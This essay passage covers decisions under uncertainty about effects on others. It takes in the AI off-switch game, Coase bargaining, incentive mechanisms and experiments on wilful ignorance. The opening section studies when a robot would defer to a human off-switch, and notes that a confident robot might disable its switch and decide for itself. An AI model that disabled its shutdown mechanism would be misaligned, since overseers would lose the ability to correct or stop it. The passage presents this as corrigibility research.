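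The robot's confidence also matters. If it is certain of U, any chance that the person will decide wrongly is a reason not to wait for their decision. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, is right not to offer the child an off-switch, because it knows roughly what to do and the child could not recognise a fault. But a robot that is wrongly certain would ignore people who were right to stop it.

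When the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ is the rate at which the person becomes more willing to permit an action as its utility U rises, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decisions follow U closely. It stops being worthwhile when the robot expects a large gain or loss and the person often overrules it for no good reason.

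Making the robot as uncertain as possible so that it always deferred would be a mistake. In a simulation in which a designer builds a robot for unknown customers, the robot was most useful on average when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first sends a signal about their preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate their utility. If the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will keep its off-switch working only if it is uncertain about that utility, and even then it may not.

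Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the person is their robot's only source of information. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. Ana also differs from the robot because she has 30 of her own at stake. Deferring to Ben would therefore give him a veto, and he may have a reason to mislead her.

### Why Ben might exaggerate

Suppose Ben would lose 10 if Ana felled the tree, and he knows she will fell it unless she believes he would lose more than 30. She will fell it if he says 10 but not if he says 40, and he loses nothing by exaggerating. If Ana expects him to do this, she can infer from a complaint only that he would lose something, and she still has to guess how much.

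Promising to compensate Ben creates a different temptation. If Ana will pay for whatever loss he reports, he has a reason to report one even if he is looking forward to the light.

Many people would tell the truth anyway, and neighbours who will see each other for years have more reason to than strangers. The procedures below are for cases where Ana cannot rely on honesty. They all use payments, so we assume one unit of money is worth one unit of utility to both Ana and Ben. If Ben were much poorer than Ana, what he was willing to pay would understate how much he cared.

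### Coase's bargain

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase begins his case for bargaining by pointing out that harms like Ben's are reciprocal. Stopping Ana from felling the tree would spare Ben a loss but impose one on her, so we have to ask which of them should bear a loss. If both know all the gains and losses and can bargain without cost, they will agree on the option with the higher total net gain, whoever has the legal right to decide.

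| | Ben would lose 80 | Ben would lose 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has the right to fell the tree | Ben pays her between 30 and 80 to keep it | She fells it |
| Ben has the right to keep the tree | Ana cannot offer enough, so it stays | Ana pays him between 10 and 30 and fells it |

In each column, the same thing happens to the tree in both rows, and only the payments differ. The bargain also fixes the problem with the veto, because Ana can now pay Ben to consent.

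According to Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, some economists think the theorem has major implications for how far governments should intervene in the economy, while others consider it a tautology. It is nearly a tautology if "bargain without cost" means that people always reach any agreement that would benefit both of them. The substantive question is whether they reach such agreements when each knows only what they themselves stand to gain or lose.

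### Bargaining with private information

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that private information generally prevents it. They consider a buyer and a seller. For the tree, Ben has the right to keep it, and Ana wants to buy his consent. No procedure can meet all four of these conditions:

1. Each does best by being honest if the other is honest.
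2. Each expects to do at least as well as without a deal, however much or little they have at stake.
3. Ana fells the tree exactly when her gain is larger than Ben's loss.
4. Nobody outside the deal adds money.

The theorem assumes that Ana's gain and Ben's loss are independent, that each could be anywhere in some range, and that the two ranges overlap. It covers every form of bargaining, including those in which people bluff. For any bargaining game, we can imagine a coordinator who asks both people for their true values and then bluffs on their behalf exactly as they would have. They would have no reason to lie to the coordinator, so a game that met the other three conditions could be turned into an honest procedure that also met them.

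Suppose that Ana's gain and Ben's loss are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each knows only their own figure. They write down a price at the same time. If Ana's offer is at least as high as Ben's demand, she pays the average of the two and fells the tree. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found a pair of strategies for this game in which neither person can do better by changing theirs. If Ben's loss is L and Ana's gain is G, then

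Ben demands ⅔L + 25

Ana offers ⅔G + 8⅓

If Ben would lose 10 and Ana would gain 30, Ben demands about 31.7 and Ana offers about 28.3, so the tree stays, although any price between 10 and 30 would have made them both better off. Ben asks for more than his loss because a higher price benefits him if the deal goes through, and he accepts some risk that it won't.

They reach a deal only if Ana's gain exceeds Ben's loss by at least 25, and therefore miss about 44 per cent of the deals that would have benefited them both. Most of the missed deals would have brought only small gains, so they still achieve about 84 per cent of the total possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other procedure can do better on average in this example unless an outsider provides money.

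Achieving every worthwhile deal requires a large subsidy. To stop Ben from overstating his loss, we could pay him Ana's whole gain when she fells the tree. To stop Ana from understating her gain, we could charge her only Ben's loss. Each then receives the entire benefit of the deal, so someone else has to contribute an amount equal to that benefit. The expected subsidy is 16.7, the same as the total expected gain from all worthwhile deals, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough.

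The theorem does not apply to the original tree example, because everyone knows that Ana gains 30 and Ben's result has only three possible values. If Ana has the right to fell the tree, Ben can offer her 50 to keep it. He will do so only if he would otherwise lose 80, and she will accept. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a similar exception, in which a fixed price of 2 works perfectly because the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. But the exception disappears if every value in between has even a small chance of occurring.

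Experiments also suggest that private information interferes with bargaining. *An experimental study of the effect of private information* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) compared two-person bargaining with and without private information. When people had it, they often failed to agree and reached significantly less efficient outcomes. The outcome also depended more on who started with the right, contrary to Coase's prediction.

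The theorem still allows good but imperfect bargains. Suppose the council sets a price of 50 for Ben's consent, and Ana fells the tree only if both accept. Neither has a reason to lie, because nothing they say can change the price. In the example with values from 0 to 100, this achieves 75 per cent of the possible gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) proves more generally that a fixed price can secure at least half of the possible gain whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

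The theorem also assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to people however much they already have. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia show that without this assumption, fully efficient deals are possible if people are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on how much they value what they are trading. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough. But in a dispute over one tree, the amounts may be too small compared with either neighbour's wealth for this to help much.

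### The pivot mechanism

If Ana and Ben cannot count on reaching a bargain, they can agree to a rule under which each does best by reporting honestly. In the pivot mechanism, everyone reports how much they would gain or lose from each option, and the option with the highest reported total is chosen. Anyone whose report changes the result pays the amount that the others lose because of it.

If Ben were not involved, Ana would fell the tree. If he reports a loss of 80, the total is −50, so the tree stays and he pays 30, the gain Ana loses because of his report. If he reports a gain or no effect, Ana fells the tree and he pays nothing. The table compares his result when he is honest with his result when he lies to get the opposite decision.

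| What felling would do for Ben | Honest report | Lie that reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | Ana fells it: +20 | It stays and he pays: −30 |
| −10 | Ana fells it: −10 | It stays and he pays: −30 |
| −80 | It stays and he pays: −30 | Ana fells it: −80 |

He can never gain by lying, even if he knows what Ana will report. The payment depends only on Ana's stake, so he can't reduce it by understating his own. In effect, he can keep the tree for 30, and he should do so if keeping it is worth more than that to him.

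The pivot mechanism belongs to a larger family that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, describe. Each person receives a payment (or pays, if the figure is negative) of

(the others' reported gains and losses from the chosen option) − (an amount that does not depend on this person's report)

If we add this payment to the person's own gain or loss, their result is the total for everybody minus an amount they cannot influence. They therefore want the option with the highest total, and they get it by reporting honestly. Under fairly general conditions, every efficient rule that makes honesty each person's best choice, whatever others report, must use payments of this form.

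But neither Ana nor Ben can keep the money. If Ben's 30 went to Ana, she could claim that the felling was worth 79 to her and collect 79 from him. In *Lecture Slides*, Holmstrom (2016) says the catch with such mechanisms is that the payments need not balance. Ben has a 0.3 chance of paying 30, so the pair expects to lose 9. This reduces the value of the decision from 31 to 22, which is still better than the 16 they would get if Ana never asked. They could give the money to someone with no stake in the tree or say in the decision. In large groups, the expected surplus may become negligible. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet report that Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved this for choices between two options when people's values come from a random sample.

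The mechanism also fails if people coordinate their lies. Suppose Ben and another neighbour, Carla, would each lose 5. Ana would gain 30, more than their combined loss, so she should fell the tree. If both report a loss of 100, the tree stays. Neither of them has to pay, because the other's report alone would have been enough to keep the tree.

### The expected externality mechanism

In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proposed a way to keep the money within the group, and Kenneth Arrow published a similar scheme that year. Each person still receives a payment for the effect of their report on others. The mechanism calculates this effect by averaging over what the others might report, given everyone's shared beliefs, rather than using their actual reports. The other participants fund the payment in equal shares.

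With two people, Ben's payment from Ana is

gᴮ(Ben's report) − gᴬ(Ana's report)

where gᴮ is Ana's expected gain given what Ben reports, and gᴬ is the expected effect on Ben given what Ana reports. Ana's payment from Ben is the same figure with the opposite sign, so the two always add up to zero.

Everyone knows that Ana gains 30, so gᴮ is 30 if Ben's report leads her to fell the tree and 0 if it doesn't. If Ana reports honestly, the expected effect on Ben is 0.5×20 = 10, because the tree stays if felling it would make him worse off.

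| Effect of felling on Ben | Decision | Payment from Ana to Ben | Ana ends with | Ben ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | Fell | 30 − 10 = 20 | 10 | 40 |
| 0 | Fell | 30 − 10 = 20 | 10 | 20 |
| −80 | Leave | 0 − 10 = −10 | 10 | −10 |

Ben's payment is 30 lower when his report saves the tree, as in the pivot mechanism, so he has the same reason to be honest. But no money leaves the pair, and the expected total is the full 31.

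Ana cannot profit by exaggerating either. Suppose the rules let her claim a gain of 90, which would mean felling the tree whatever Ben said. The expected effect on him would then be −14, so gᴬ would fall from 10 to −14. She would end up with −14 if Ben gained or didn't mind, and +16 if he lost. Her average would be −5 instead of 10, a loss of 15, which is also what the pair loses by deciding without Ben's information.

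The mechanism requires stronger assumptions about people's beliefs than the pivot mechanism does. Answering truthfully is each person's best choice only if the others do so too and the mechanism uses the probabilities people really hold. The main proof also requires that what each person believes about the others does not depend on their own situation. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call this very restrictive, because it implies that everybody knows everybody else's beliefs. When there are finitely many possible reports, they prove the result under a weaker condition. But if Ana and Ben disagree about how likely he was to mind, the payments may no longer reward truthful answers.

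Some people may also do better by refusing to take part. If Ben has the right to keep the tree and would lose 80 if it were felled, he ends up with −10, although he could have refused and lost nothing. If Ana has the right to fell it, she gets 10 when she could have felled it and gained 30. In this second case, a flat fee of 20 from Ben to Ana would solve the problem without affecting anyone's incentives. Ana would then have 30 in every case, and Ben would have 20, 0 or −30, the same as if he could buy the tree's survival from her for 30. Such a fee is possible only because everyone knows what Ana gains. If both stakes were private and varied over overlapping ranges, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would apply, and no fee could make everyone willing to take part.

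People may also have private opinions about how an action affects others, as when a neighbour thinks Ana has underestimated how much the owls matter to Ben's children. *Externality Assessments, Welfare Judgments, and Mechanism Design* finds that, under reasonable assumptions, a rule cannot use such opinions if it must also follow unanimous preferences, keep the money within the group, and reward honesty whatever the distribution of people's private information. Such a rule must maximise the sum of private payoffs and leave out the externalities.

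### Paying for the harm afterwards

Ana could also act first and pay Ben for any loss he suffers. Coase begins with this kind of liability, using the example of cattle that stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops. If the cattle-raiser must pay for all the damage, and setting prices and making payments costs nothing, he will enlarge his herd only if the extra animals are worth more than the crops they destroy.

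Liability gives Ana a reason to ask even if she is selfish. If she fells the tree without asking, she expects to keep 30 − 0.3×80 = 6. If she asks first and leaves the tree whenever Ben would lose 80, she expects 0.7×30 = 21. His answer is therefore worth 15 to her, as much as it is worth to the two of them together. Without liability, it would be worth nothing to her unless she cared about him. Ben also has no reason to exaggerate beforehand, because full compensation would leave him no worse off. He may still exaggerate afterwards, when a court has to decide how much he lost.

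If Ana cannot ask first, liability can make her too cautious, because she pays for Ben's losses but does not collect his gains. Suppose he could lose 110 instead of 80. She would expect to pay 33, more than she gains, so she would leave the tree even though felling it has an expected total of +7. But if she could pay no more than 40, she might be too reckless. With a possible loss of 200, felling would have an expected total of −20, but she would expect to pay only 12 and would go ahead.

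Full compensation also removes Ben's reason to protect himself. Suppose he could put up a screen for 15 that would reduce his loss from 80 to 10. The felling would then cost him 25, which is less than Ana gains, so the best plan is to put up the screen and fell the tree. But if Ana has to cover his whole loss either way, he has no reason to buy the screen.

The next table gives the expected results of the arrangements in the original example, compared with leaving the tree alone.

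| Arrangement | Ana | Ben | Paid to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana fells the tree without asking | 30 | −14 | 0 |
| She fells it without asking and compensates any loss | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| She asks, and Ben is honest without any payments | 21 | 10 | 0 |
| Pivot mechanism | 21 | 1 | 9 |
| Expected externality mechanism | 10 | 21 | 0 |
| Ben can buy the tree's survival from Ana for 30 | 30 | 1 | 0 |

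Three of the arrangements achieve the full 31 but divide it very differently. Which division is fair depends partly on who should have started with the right to decide, and none of these procedures determines that.

### Bargaining while still learning

So far, Ana and Ben have known what the tree is worth to them. Two firms on a river may not know their own payoffs if one is still trying out production levels and the other is still finding out how much each level pollutes its water. In *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024) ask whether Coase's result still holds when both sides have to learn their own payoffs. In their model, an upstream and a downstream player each choose an action from the same list in every round. The upstream player's reward depends only on its own action, while the downstream player's reward depends on both players' actions.

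Without payments, an upstream player that learns well will settle on the action that is best for itself. If a different action would be better for the two players together, they keep losing about the same amount every round. Better learning does not help, because the upstream player gains nothing by taking the other player's losses into account.

Scheid and colleagues then let the downstream player offer a payment for a particular action. The downstream player first estimates the lowest payment that would persuade the upstream player to take each action. To do this, it offers the same amount for many rounds, counts how often the upstream player accepts, then tries a higher or lower amount. Once it has estimated these payments, it uses an ordinary learning method to find the action with the highest reward after subtracting the payment.

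The smallest sufficient payment equals what the upstream player gives up by not taking its favourite action. The downstream player therefore bears both players' losses, so its best choice is also best for the pair. Scheid and colleagues prove that the average shortfall per round approaches zero. When both players use one standard learning method, the total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so reducing the average shortfall to a tenth may take about 10,000 times as many rounds.

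They also ran a simulation with ten production levels and 5 million rounds. The upstream firm's own best level was 5, and the best for both firms was 8. With payments, the firms converged on 8.

The proof assumes that the upstream player follows a learning rule that soon favours the actions with the highest payoff, and that the downstream player has some idea of how fast it learns. A shrewder upstream player might refuse good offers for a while to make the downstream player think it needed more. Scheid and colleagues cite a study of bargaining between Danish waterworks and farmers, whom the waterworks could pay to pollute less. The bargaining failed to produce the result Coase predicted, which the study attributed to transaction costs, imperfect information and people who did not maximise their own gains. This model deals with only some of those problems, and it needs many repetitions. Ana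 and Ben could use something like it to settle how late she may play music, but not whether she may fell the tree, because she can do that only once.

### People who cannot be asked

Some of those affected cannot give a useful answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they would not give the toddler an off-switch because the child's ability to reason is limited, and that this reason would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. If Ben could not speak, Ana should find another way to communicate with him before deciding on his behalf. Even a toddler can say whether something hurts, so someone who cannot judge a whole plan may still provide part of the information.

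Ana has to rely on indirect evidence or a representative for people who are unconscious or not yet born. A representative can take part in a bargain or file a report under the pivot mechanism, but the payments no longer guarantee honesty. Someone who speaks for the owls and pays nothing can claim that they would lose a million. If she has to pay with her own money, she may understate their loss to pay less.

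A bargain can also leave out people who arrive later. Suppose Ben plans to move next year and would lose only 5 before then, while the next owner would lose 75. Ana could pay Ben 10 for his consent, and both would be better off, although the total including the next owner would be 30 − 5 − 75 = −50. If buyers notice the missing shade and offer less for the house, Ben bears the later loss and will demand more from Ana. But the price won't reflect the loss if buyers overlook it, or if it falls on people too far in the future to affect what anyone will pay today. If Ana leaves the tree, she can ask the next owner, which is another reason to wait when she would lose little by the delay.

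## What do people do when unsure how they affect others?

A truthful answer from Ben would be worth 15 to him and Ana together, but Ana might prefer not to hear it. Experiments can show where her judgement is likely to go wrong, and whether people already reason as philosophers and economists recommend. They cannot show what she ought to do, because most people may choose badly in the same situation.

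### Choosing not to look

In a dictator game, one person (the decider) chooses how much money they and a stranger (the receiver) will get, and the receiver has no say. Dana, Weber and Kuang changed the game in 2007 so that deciders did not know how their choice would affect the receiver unless they asked to see it, which cost nothing. Kappes and colleagues used a version with these amounts, in cents:

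| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 (probability 0.5) | Decider 100, receiver 10 | Decider 85, receiver 85 |
| Game 2 (probability 0.5) | Decider 100, receiver 85 | Decider 85, receiver 10 |

The decider can see that A pays them 100 and B pays them 85, but not which game they are in. In Game 1, helping the receiver means choosing B and giving up 15. In Game 2, A is better for both people.

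Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested how robust the 2007 result was in an experiment. They report that people ignored the consequences for someone else's payoff when they had an effortless way to do so. Kappes and colleagues found the same. In their second study, with 1,193 people in the analysis, more than two thirds chose B when they knew they were in Game 1. When the game was hidden, only about a third looked and then chose the option that was better for the receiver.

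We can work out what looking is worth.

| What the decider does | Decider's average | Receiver's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes A without looking | 100 | 47.5 | 147.5 |
| Takes B without looking | 85 | 47.5 | 132.5 |
| Looks, then picks the better option for the receiver | 92.5 | 85 | 177.5 |

Looking raises the average total by 30, because the decider gets 7.5 less on average and the receiver gets 37.5 more. If the decider had no way to look, taking A would be reasonable, because the receiver could expect 47.5 either way. Staying ignorant is hard to defend when a click would resolve the uncertainty. Even a completely selfish person loses nothing by looking, since they can still take A afterwards.

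*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of many such experiments. On average, 40 per cent of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others, and this lowered altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points. The analysis covers 56 treatment effects and 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, so it is a better guide to the size of the effect than any single experiment. The drop in Kappes and colleagues' study was about twice as large, perhaps partly because they counted a hidden-game choice as prosocial only if the decider had looked first. Someone who gave up 15 cents by choosing B without looking was not counted.

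Vu and colleagues describe wilful ignorance as an excuse for selfishness. Deciders who take A without looking can think they may well have been in Game 2. But not everyone who skips the button needs an excuse, since some may be in a hurry or not care. In Kappes and colleagues' first study, more than 90 per cent of those who looked and found themselves in Game 1 chose B. This suggests that most people who looked wanted to help, but we can't tell from it what the others would have done if they had seen the amounts.

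People can also deceive themselves about probabilities. Kappes and colleagues cite earlier research in which people underestimated the chance that a choice in their own favour would harm someone else. A small error of this kind could change Ana's decision when the totals are close. In the version where Ben could lose 140, moving 0.05 of probability from the bad case to the good one would raise the expected total from −2 to +6.

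These games involve small sums and strangers who will never meet. Ana may have more reason than the participants to avoid asking Ben, because asking takes some effort and she would then have to live beside someone whose wishes she had heard and perhaps ignored. If she notices that she is putting off asking, she should consider whether she already suspects that he would mind.

### Uncertainty about how much it matters

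Most of this research is about doubt over what a choice will lead to (outcome uncertainty). Kappes and colleagues asked whether doubt about how much the result matters to the other person (impact uncertainty) also serves as an excuse.

An earlier experiment led them to suspect that it might not. Participants could earn money by having electric shocks given to themselves or to a stranger, and most were more reluctant to harm the stranger. Many explained that they knew how much they could take themselves but were less sure about the other person.

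In the first study, 833 online workers played either the hidden game or the ordinary one, in which they knew that A would leave the receiver with 10. Some learned that the receiver was near the bottom of the income scale, and others that the receiver was near the top. A third group learned that the receiver could be anywhere on the scale. A control group learned nothing about the receiver's income.

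People who knew that the receiver might be poor or rich chose the generous option more often than those who knew the receiver was rich, and about as often as those who knew the receiver was poor. They also chose it more often than the control group, with a Cramér's V of 0.12, which is a difference of about 12 percentage points when about half of all participants are generous. Hiding the game had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, at 0.81 standard deviations (Cohen's d), compared with 0.38 for all the information about income.

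The remaining studies ruled out several other explanations:

| Participants | What the experimenters changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,320 | They drew the receiver at random from one poor, one middle-income and one rich person | Same pattern, but a smaller difference from the control group (V = 0.08) |
| 742 | Participants judged how socially appropriate each choice was | Selfishness seemed more acceptable when the game was hidden, and less acceptable when the receiver might be poor than when the receiver was rich |
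| 807 | The control group also read that some receivers are poor | A 50 per cent chance of a poor receiver still raised generosity (V = 0.12), but a 10 per cent chance had no clear effect |
| 862 | The receiver might be an introvert or an extrovert | No effect: 73 per cent generous, against 69 per cent in the control group |
| 903 | Participants imagined having a contagious flu and wanting to go to work | They were more willing to stay at home if they might infect a vulnerable colleague |
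| 468 | The experimenters stated the uncertainty about income once or repeated it | Only repeating it raised generosity (V = 0.12) |

Kappes and colleagues suggest that people under impact uncertainty try to avoid the worst case. But the expected-value rule could produce the same choices. Suppose someone values a cent given to a poor receiver at 0.5 of a cent of her own, with weights of 0.3 for a middle-income receiver and 0.1 for a rich one. Choosing B costs her 15 cents and gives the receiver 75 more, so she should choose it if the average weight is above 0.2. The average is 0.5 if the receiver is certainly poor and 0.3 if all three income levels are equally likely, so she chooses B in both cases. If the receiver has a 10 per cent chance of being poor and a 90 per cent chance of being rich, the average is 0.14 and she keeps the money, whereas someone who always prepared for the worst case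 would act as if the receiver were poor and choose B.

This decider would fit the results for the 10 per cent chance better than a worst-case reasoner would, although the study does not settle the matter. Kappes and colleagues tentatively propose that uncertainty affects people only once the chance of serious harm passes some threshold. Their estimates for the different chances overlap too much to show whether such a threshold exists or where it might lie.

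The expected-value rule does not explain why the control group was less generous. They read nothing about income, so they did not know the receiver's income either, and some participants in the first study guessed, on average, that half of the workers on the site were poor. The control group therefore had reason to be generous, but nobody had drawn their attention to it. The last study supports this explanation, since people who read about the receiver's uncertain income only once were no more generous than the control group. However, that study's overall result was only just significant (p = 0.049).

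The two kinds of uncertainty also differ in whether people could resolve them. Deciders could find out which game they were in with a click, but they had no way to learn what the receiver earned. This may explain part of the difference in their behavior. To test this, an experiment would have to let some participants look up the receiver's income and prevent others from finding out which game they were in.

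Other papers, including *A dual-process approach to prosocial behavior under COVID-19 uncertainty*, have taken up the distinction, but the clearest replication of the income experiment is still Kappes and colleagues' own. The flu study extends the result beyond money, though it measured only what people said they would do in an imaginary case.

Ana can use the finding about attention without accepting the worst-case theory. Someone who thinks about "the neighbours" in general may overlook what Ben could lose. If she writes down the three ways the felling could turn out for him, she at least has to decide how much weight to give the loss of 80.

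### Giving less to people one knows less well

Suppose you can give $100 to someone who shares your religion or to someone who does not. You might favour the first person because you care more about people like yourself, or you might care about both equally but be less sure what the money would mean to the second. The economists Anujit Chakraborty and Luca Henkel try to separate these explanations in *The Role of Interpersonal Uncertainty in Prosocial Behavior*.

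They asked 240 people to divide money between a member of their own group (the ingroup) and a member of another group (the outgroup). In the "social" version, the two recipients received the money. In the "non-social" version, the participants divided it only on paper and nobody else received anything. The participant instead earned

(share for the ingroup member × that person's valuation) + (share for the outgroup member × that person's valuation)

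For half of the participants, the valuation was the amount the person would pay today for a $100 gift card arriving in six weeks. If a participant put 40 per cent on an ingroup member who would pay $80 and 60 per cent on an outgroup member who would pay $60, they earned 0.4×80 + 0.6×60 = $68. The other half made similar choices, but the valuation was the number of tedious computer tasks the person would do to earn a $10 bonus.

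Participants did not know the valuations, so the non-social version was a gamble on two strangers. Neither stranger could gain anything, so caring more about one was no reason to favour that person. A cautious participant might still favour the ingroup member. Suppose she thinks the ingroup member would pay $70 or $90 for the card and the outgroup member $50 or $110, with the two amounts equally likely in each case. Both average $80, but her earnings vary least if she puts 90 per cent on the ingroup member.

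Another 120 people played both versions with themselves as one of the two recipients. The table shows the average amount out of $100 that went to the ingroup member or to the participant. It uses only the version each person played first, and amounts from the bonus experiment are multiplied by 10.

| Who gets the larger share | Social | Non-social |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with the same interests | $57.75 | $58.61 |
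| Someone with the same political views | $70.66 | $64.60 |
| Someone with the same religious beliefs | $60.73 | $61.29 |
| The participant | $69.05 | $64.12 |

People who showed more bias in one version tended to show more in the other, with a correlation of 0.60 for groups and 0.71 for oneself. Participants also said they were less sure how much outgroup members would value the reward than how much members of their own group would. Those with a larger gap in certainty tended to give more to their own group (a correlation of 0.37).

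Participants might have confused the two versions and divided the money out of habit. To check, Chakraborty and Henkel changed the payment rule. When they tripled the outgroup member's valuation, the average share for the ingroup member fell from about 61 to 42 per cent, so people had noticed the rule. But a dollar placed on the outgroup member now earned more unless the ingroup member valued the card more than three times as highly. To earn the most, participants should have put almost everything on the outgroup member. Their much more even split suggests that habit, or a liking for roughly equal shares, also influenced the non-social choices.

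A further experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the uncertainty. They told 120 people how many tasks each possible recipient had been willing to do for the bonus. In one group of recipients, both would do 12 tasks. In the other, one would do 4 and the other 22, and participants did not know which would get the money. When participants had no information about shared interests or politics, they gave $6.00 out of $10 to the group where both would do 12, even though the other group averaged 13.

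Chakraborty and Henkel then added information about who belonged to the participant's own group.

| Which group's valuations are uncertain | Average given to the ingroup, out of $10 |
|---|---|
| Neither | $5.74 |
| The outgroup's | $6.37 |
| The ingroup's | $4.89 |

Uncertainty moved the average choice by $0.74 in either direction, which is half the difference between $6.37 and $4.89. The average of the three amounts is $0.67 above an even split, which is the paper's estimate of how much people favoured their own group for its own sake. The 2024 version of *The Role of Interpersonal Uncertainty in Prosocial Behavior* concludes that uncertainty matters about as much as social preferences.

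This comparison depends on the groups and numbers the researchers chose. For shared politics, the preference for one's own group was worth $0.96 and uncertainty $0.72. For shared hobbies, the figures were $0.37 and $0.76. If the two uncertain recipients had been willing to do 11 and 13 tasks instead of 4 and 22, uncertainty would probably have mattered much less. About a third of people responded to uncertainty but showed no preference for their own group, 17 per cent preferred their own group but did not respond to uncertainty, 31 per cent did both and 20 per cent did neither.

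Uncertainty explains less when people can take money somebody else has earned. In the social version, 123 participants took an average of $41 out of $100 for themselves, compared with the $69 people kept when nobody had earned the money. In the matching non-social version, Chakraborty and Henkel based the payment on the lowest price at which the other person would sell the gift card. The amount participants put on themselves fell by only about $12 in this version, compared with $27 in the social one. In the social version, 22 per cent took nothing, compared with 3 per cent in the non-social one. They may have thought it wrong to take someone's earnings, whatever the money was worth to that person.

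The paper has appeared in several working-paper series since 2024, most recently from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics in 2025, and economics indexes list no journal version. Readers therefore have to rely on the researchers' own checks, which include publishing their study plans in advance.

Even if people do choose this way, it is doubtful that they should. Someone who makes many small gifts to different strangers can expect the lucky and unlucky cases to balance out, so caution about each gift mostly lowers the total benefit. Caution also means that some people get less just because donors know little about them. If Ana favours a neighbour she knows well over Ben, she should ask whether the neighbour would gain more or whether she is just surer of the neighbour's gain.

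### Why uncertainty has opposite effects

A dislike of bad results could explain both these findings and those of Kappes and colleagues, although they seem to conflict. In the income games, keeping the extra 15 cents risked leaving a poor person with almost nothing, and people gave more when they were unsure what the money meant to the receiver. In the group experiments, the money went to one stranger or another, and the risk was that it would go to someone who hardly valued it. There, people gave less to whichever group they were less sure about.

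If this is right, Ana's uncertainty about Ben will push her in different directions in different choices. When she considers felling the tree, the risk is that he loses 80, so caution favours leaving it. If she were choosing whether to give a basket of apples to Ben or to another neighbour, the risk might be that Ben doesn't eat them, so caution would favour the neighbour.

Vives and FeldmanHall (2018), in *Tolerance to ambiguous uncertainty predicts prosocial behavior*, studied a different kind of uncertainty, about what other people will do. They first measured how willing 103 people were to accept gambles with known and with unknown odds. The participants then played a game in groups of four, in which each could keep $8 or put it into a pool that the experimenters doubled and shared equally. People who were comfortable with unknown odds contributed more often, while comfort with known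 odds made no clear difference.

Putting $8 into the pool adds $4 to everyone's share, whatever the others do, so contributors know exactly how much they help. They are unsure only whether they will get enough back from the others to cover their own $4 cost. The finding therefore does not show that people who tolerate uncertainty are kinder when they cannot tell how they affect others. The link also weakened as participants learned how people usually behaved.

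### Do people take fewer risks for others?

Psychologists have compared the gambles people choose for others with the gambles people choose for themselves. Pavel Atanasov combined 28 such comparisons from 18 studies with 4,784 participants, and Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* reproduces the abstract of his analysis. People were slightly more cautious for others (d = 0.15). If caution follows a bell curve in both groups, a random person choosing for someone else would be more cautious than a random person choosing for themselves about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

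The extra caution appeared where people could lose something (d = 0.33) but not where they could only gain (d = −0.06). Atanasov suggests that people care more about avoiding blame for a loss than about getting credit for a gain. Caution was also greater in studies where the two people had a reciprocal relationship, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.155).

*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), a larger analysis of 78 effects from 49 studies with 7,576 participants, found no general difference between the risks people take for themselves and for others. People were more cautious for others than for themselves in medical decisions, and less cautious in personal ones, such as whether to ask someone out. In financial decisions, the direction of the difference depended on whether the experimenters described the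 options as gains or losses.

People choosing for themselves usually prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but will gamble to avoid a sure loss. Batteux and colleagues found that people deciding about money for others took more risk with gains and less with losses than they would for themselves. Both changes brought their choices closer to risk neutrality. One explanation is that people feel less hope and fear about someone else's money, so they weigh the odds more calmly. On this view, Ana might judge Ben's chances more evenly than he would, but might also fail to imagine how much he dreads losing his shade.

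*Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), another meta-analysis, also reports mixed results, with some studies finding much more risk-taking for others and some finding no such effect. An average close to zero can therefore hide real differences in both directions. It does not show that people always treat others' risks like their own, and Ana will not necessarily be too cautious for Ben.

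The blame explanation has mixed support. Batteux and colleagues cite one investment experiment in which people took more risk for others, but not when they were accountable for the result. They also cite evidence that doctors choose more conservatively for patients partly because they fear legal action. But *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* predicts that if people want to avoid blame, they should prefer sure gains and avoid sure losses more for others than for themselves. The average pattern in financial decisions is the reverse. When people do choose cautiously to avoid blame, their caution is a poor model for Ana because it may leave Ben worse off.

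People may also be cautious because they are uncertain about the recipient. In *Other People's Money*, participants chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. Those who were less certain about the other person tended to choose the sooner payment for them. The researchers reason that a stranger may need the money now, dislike waiting or be about to leave the country. Choosing the sooner payment makes sense for a single choice, though a patient stranger would have preferred the later one.

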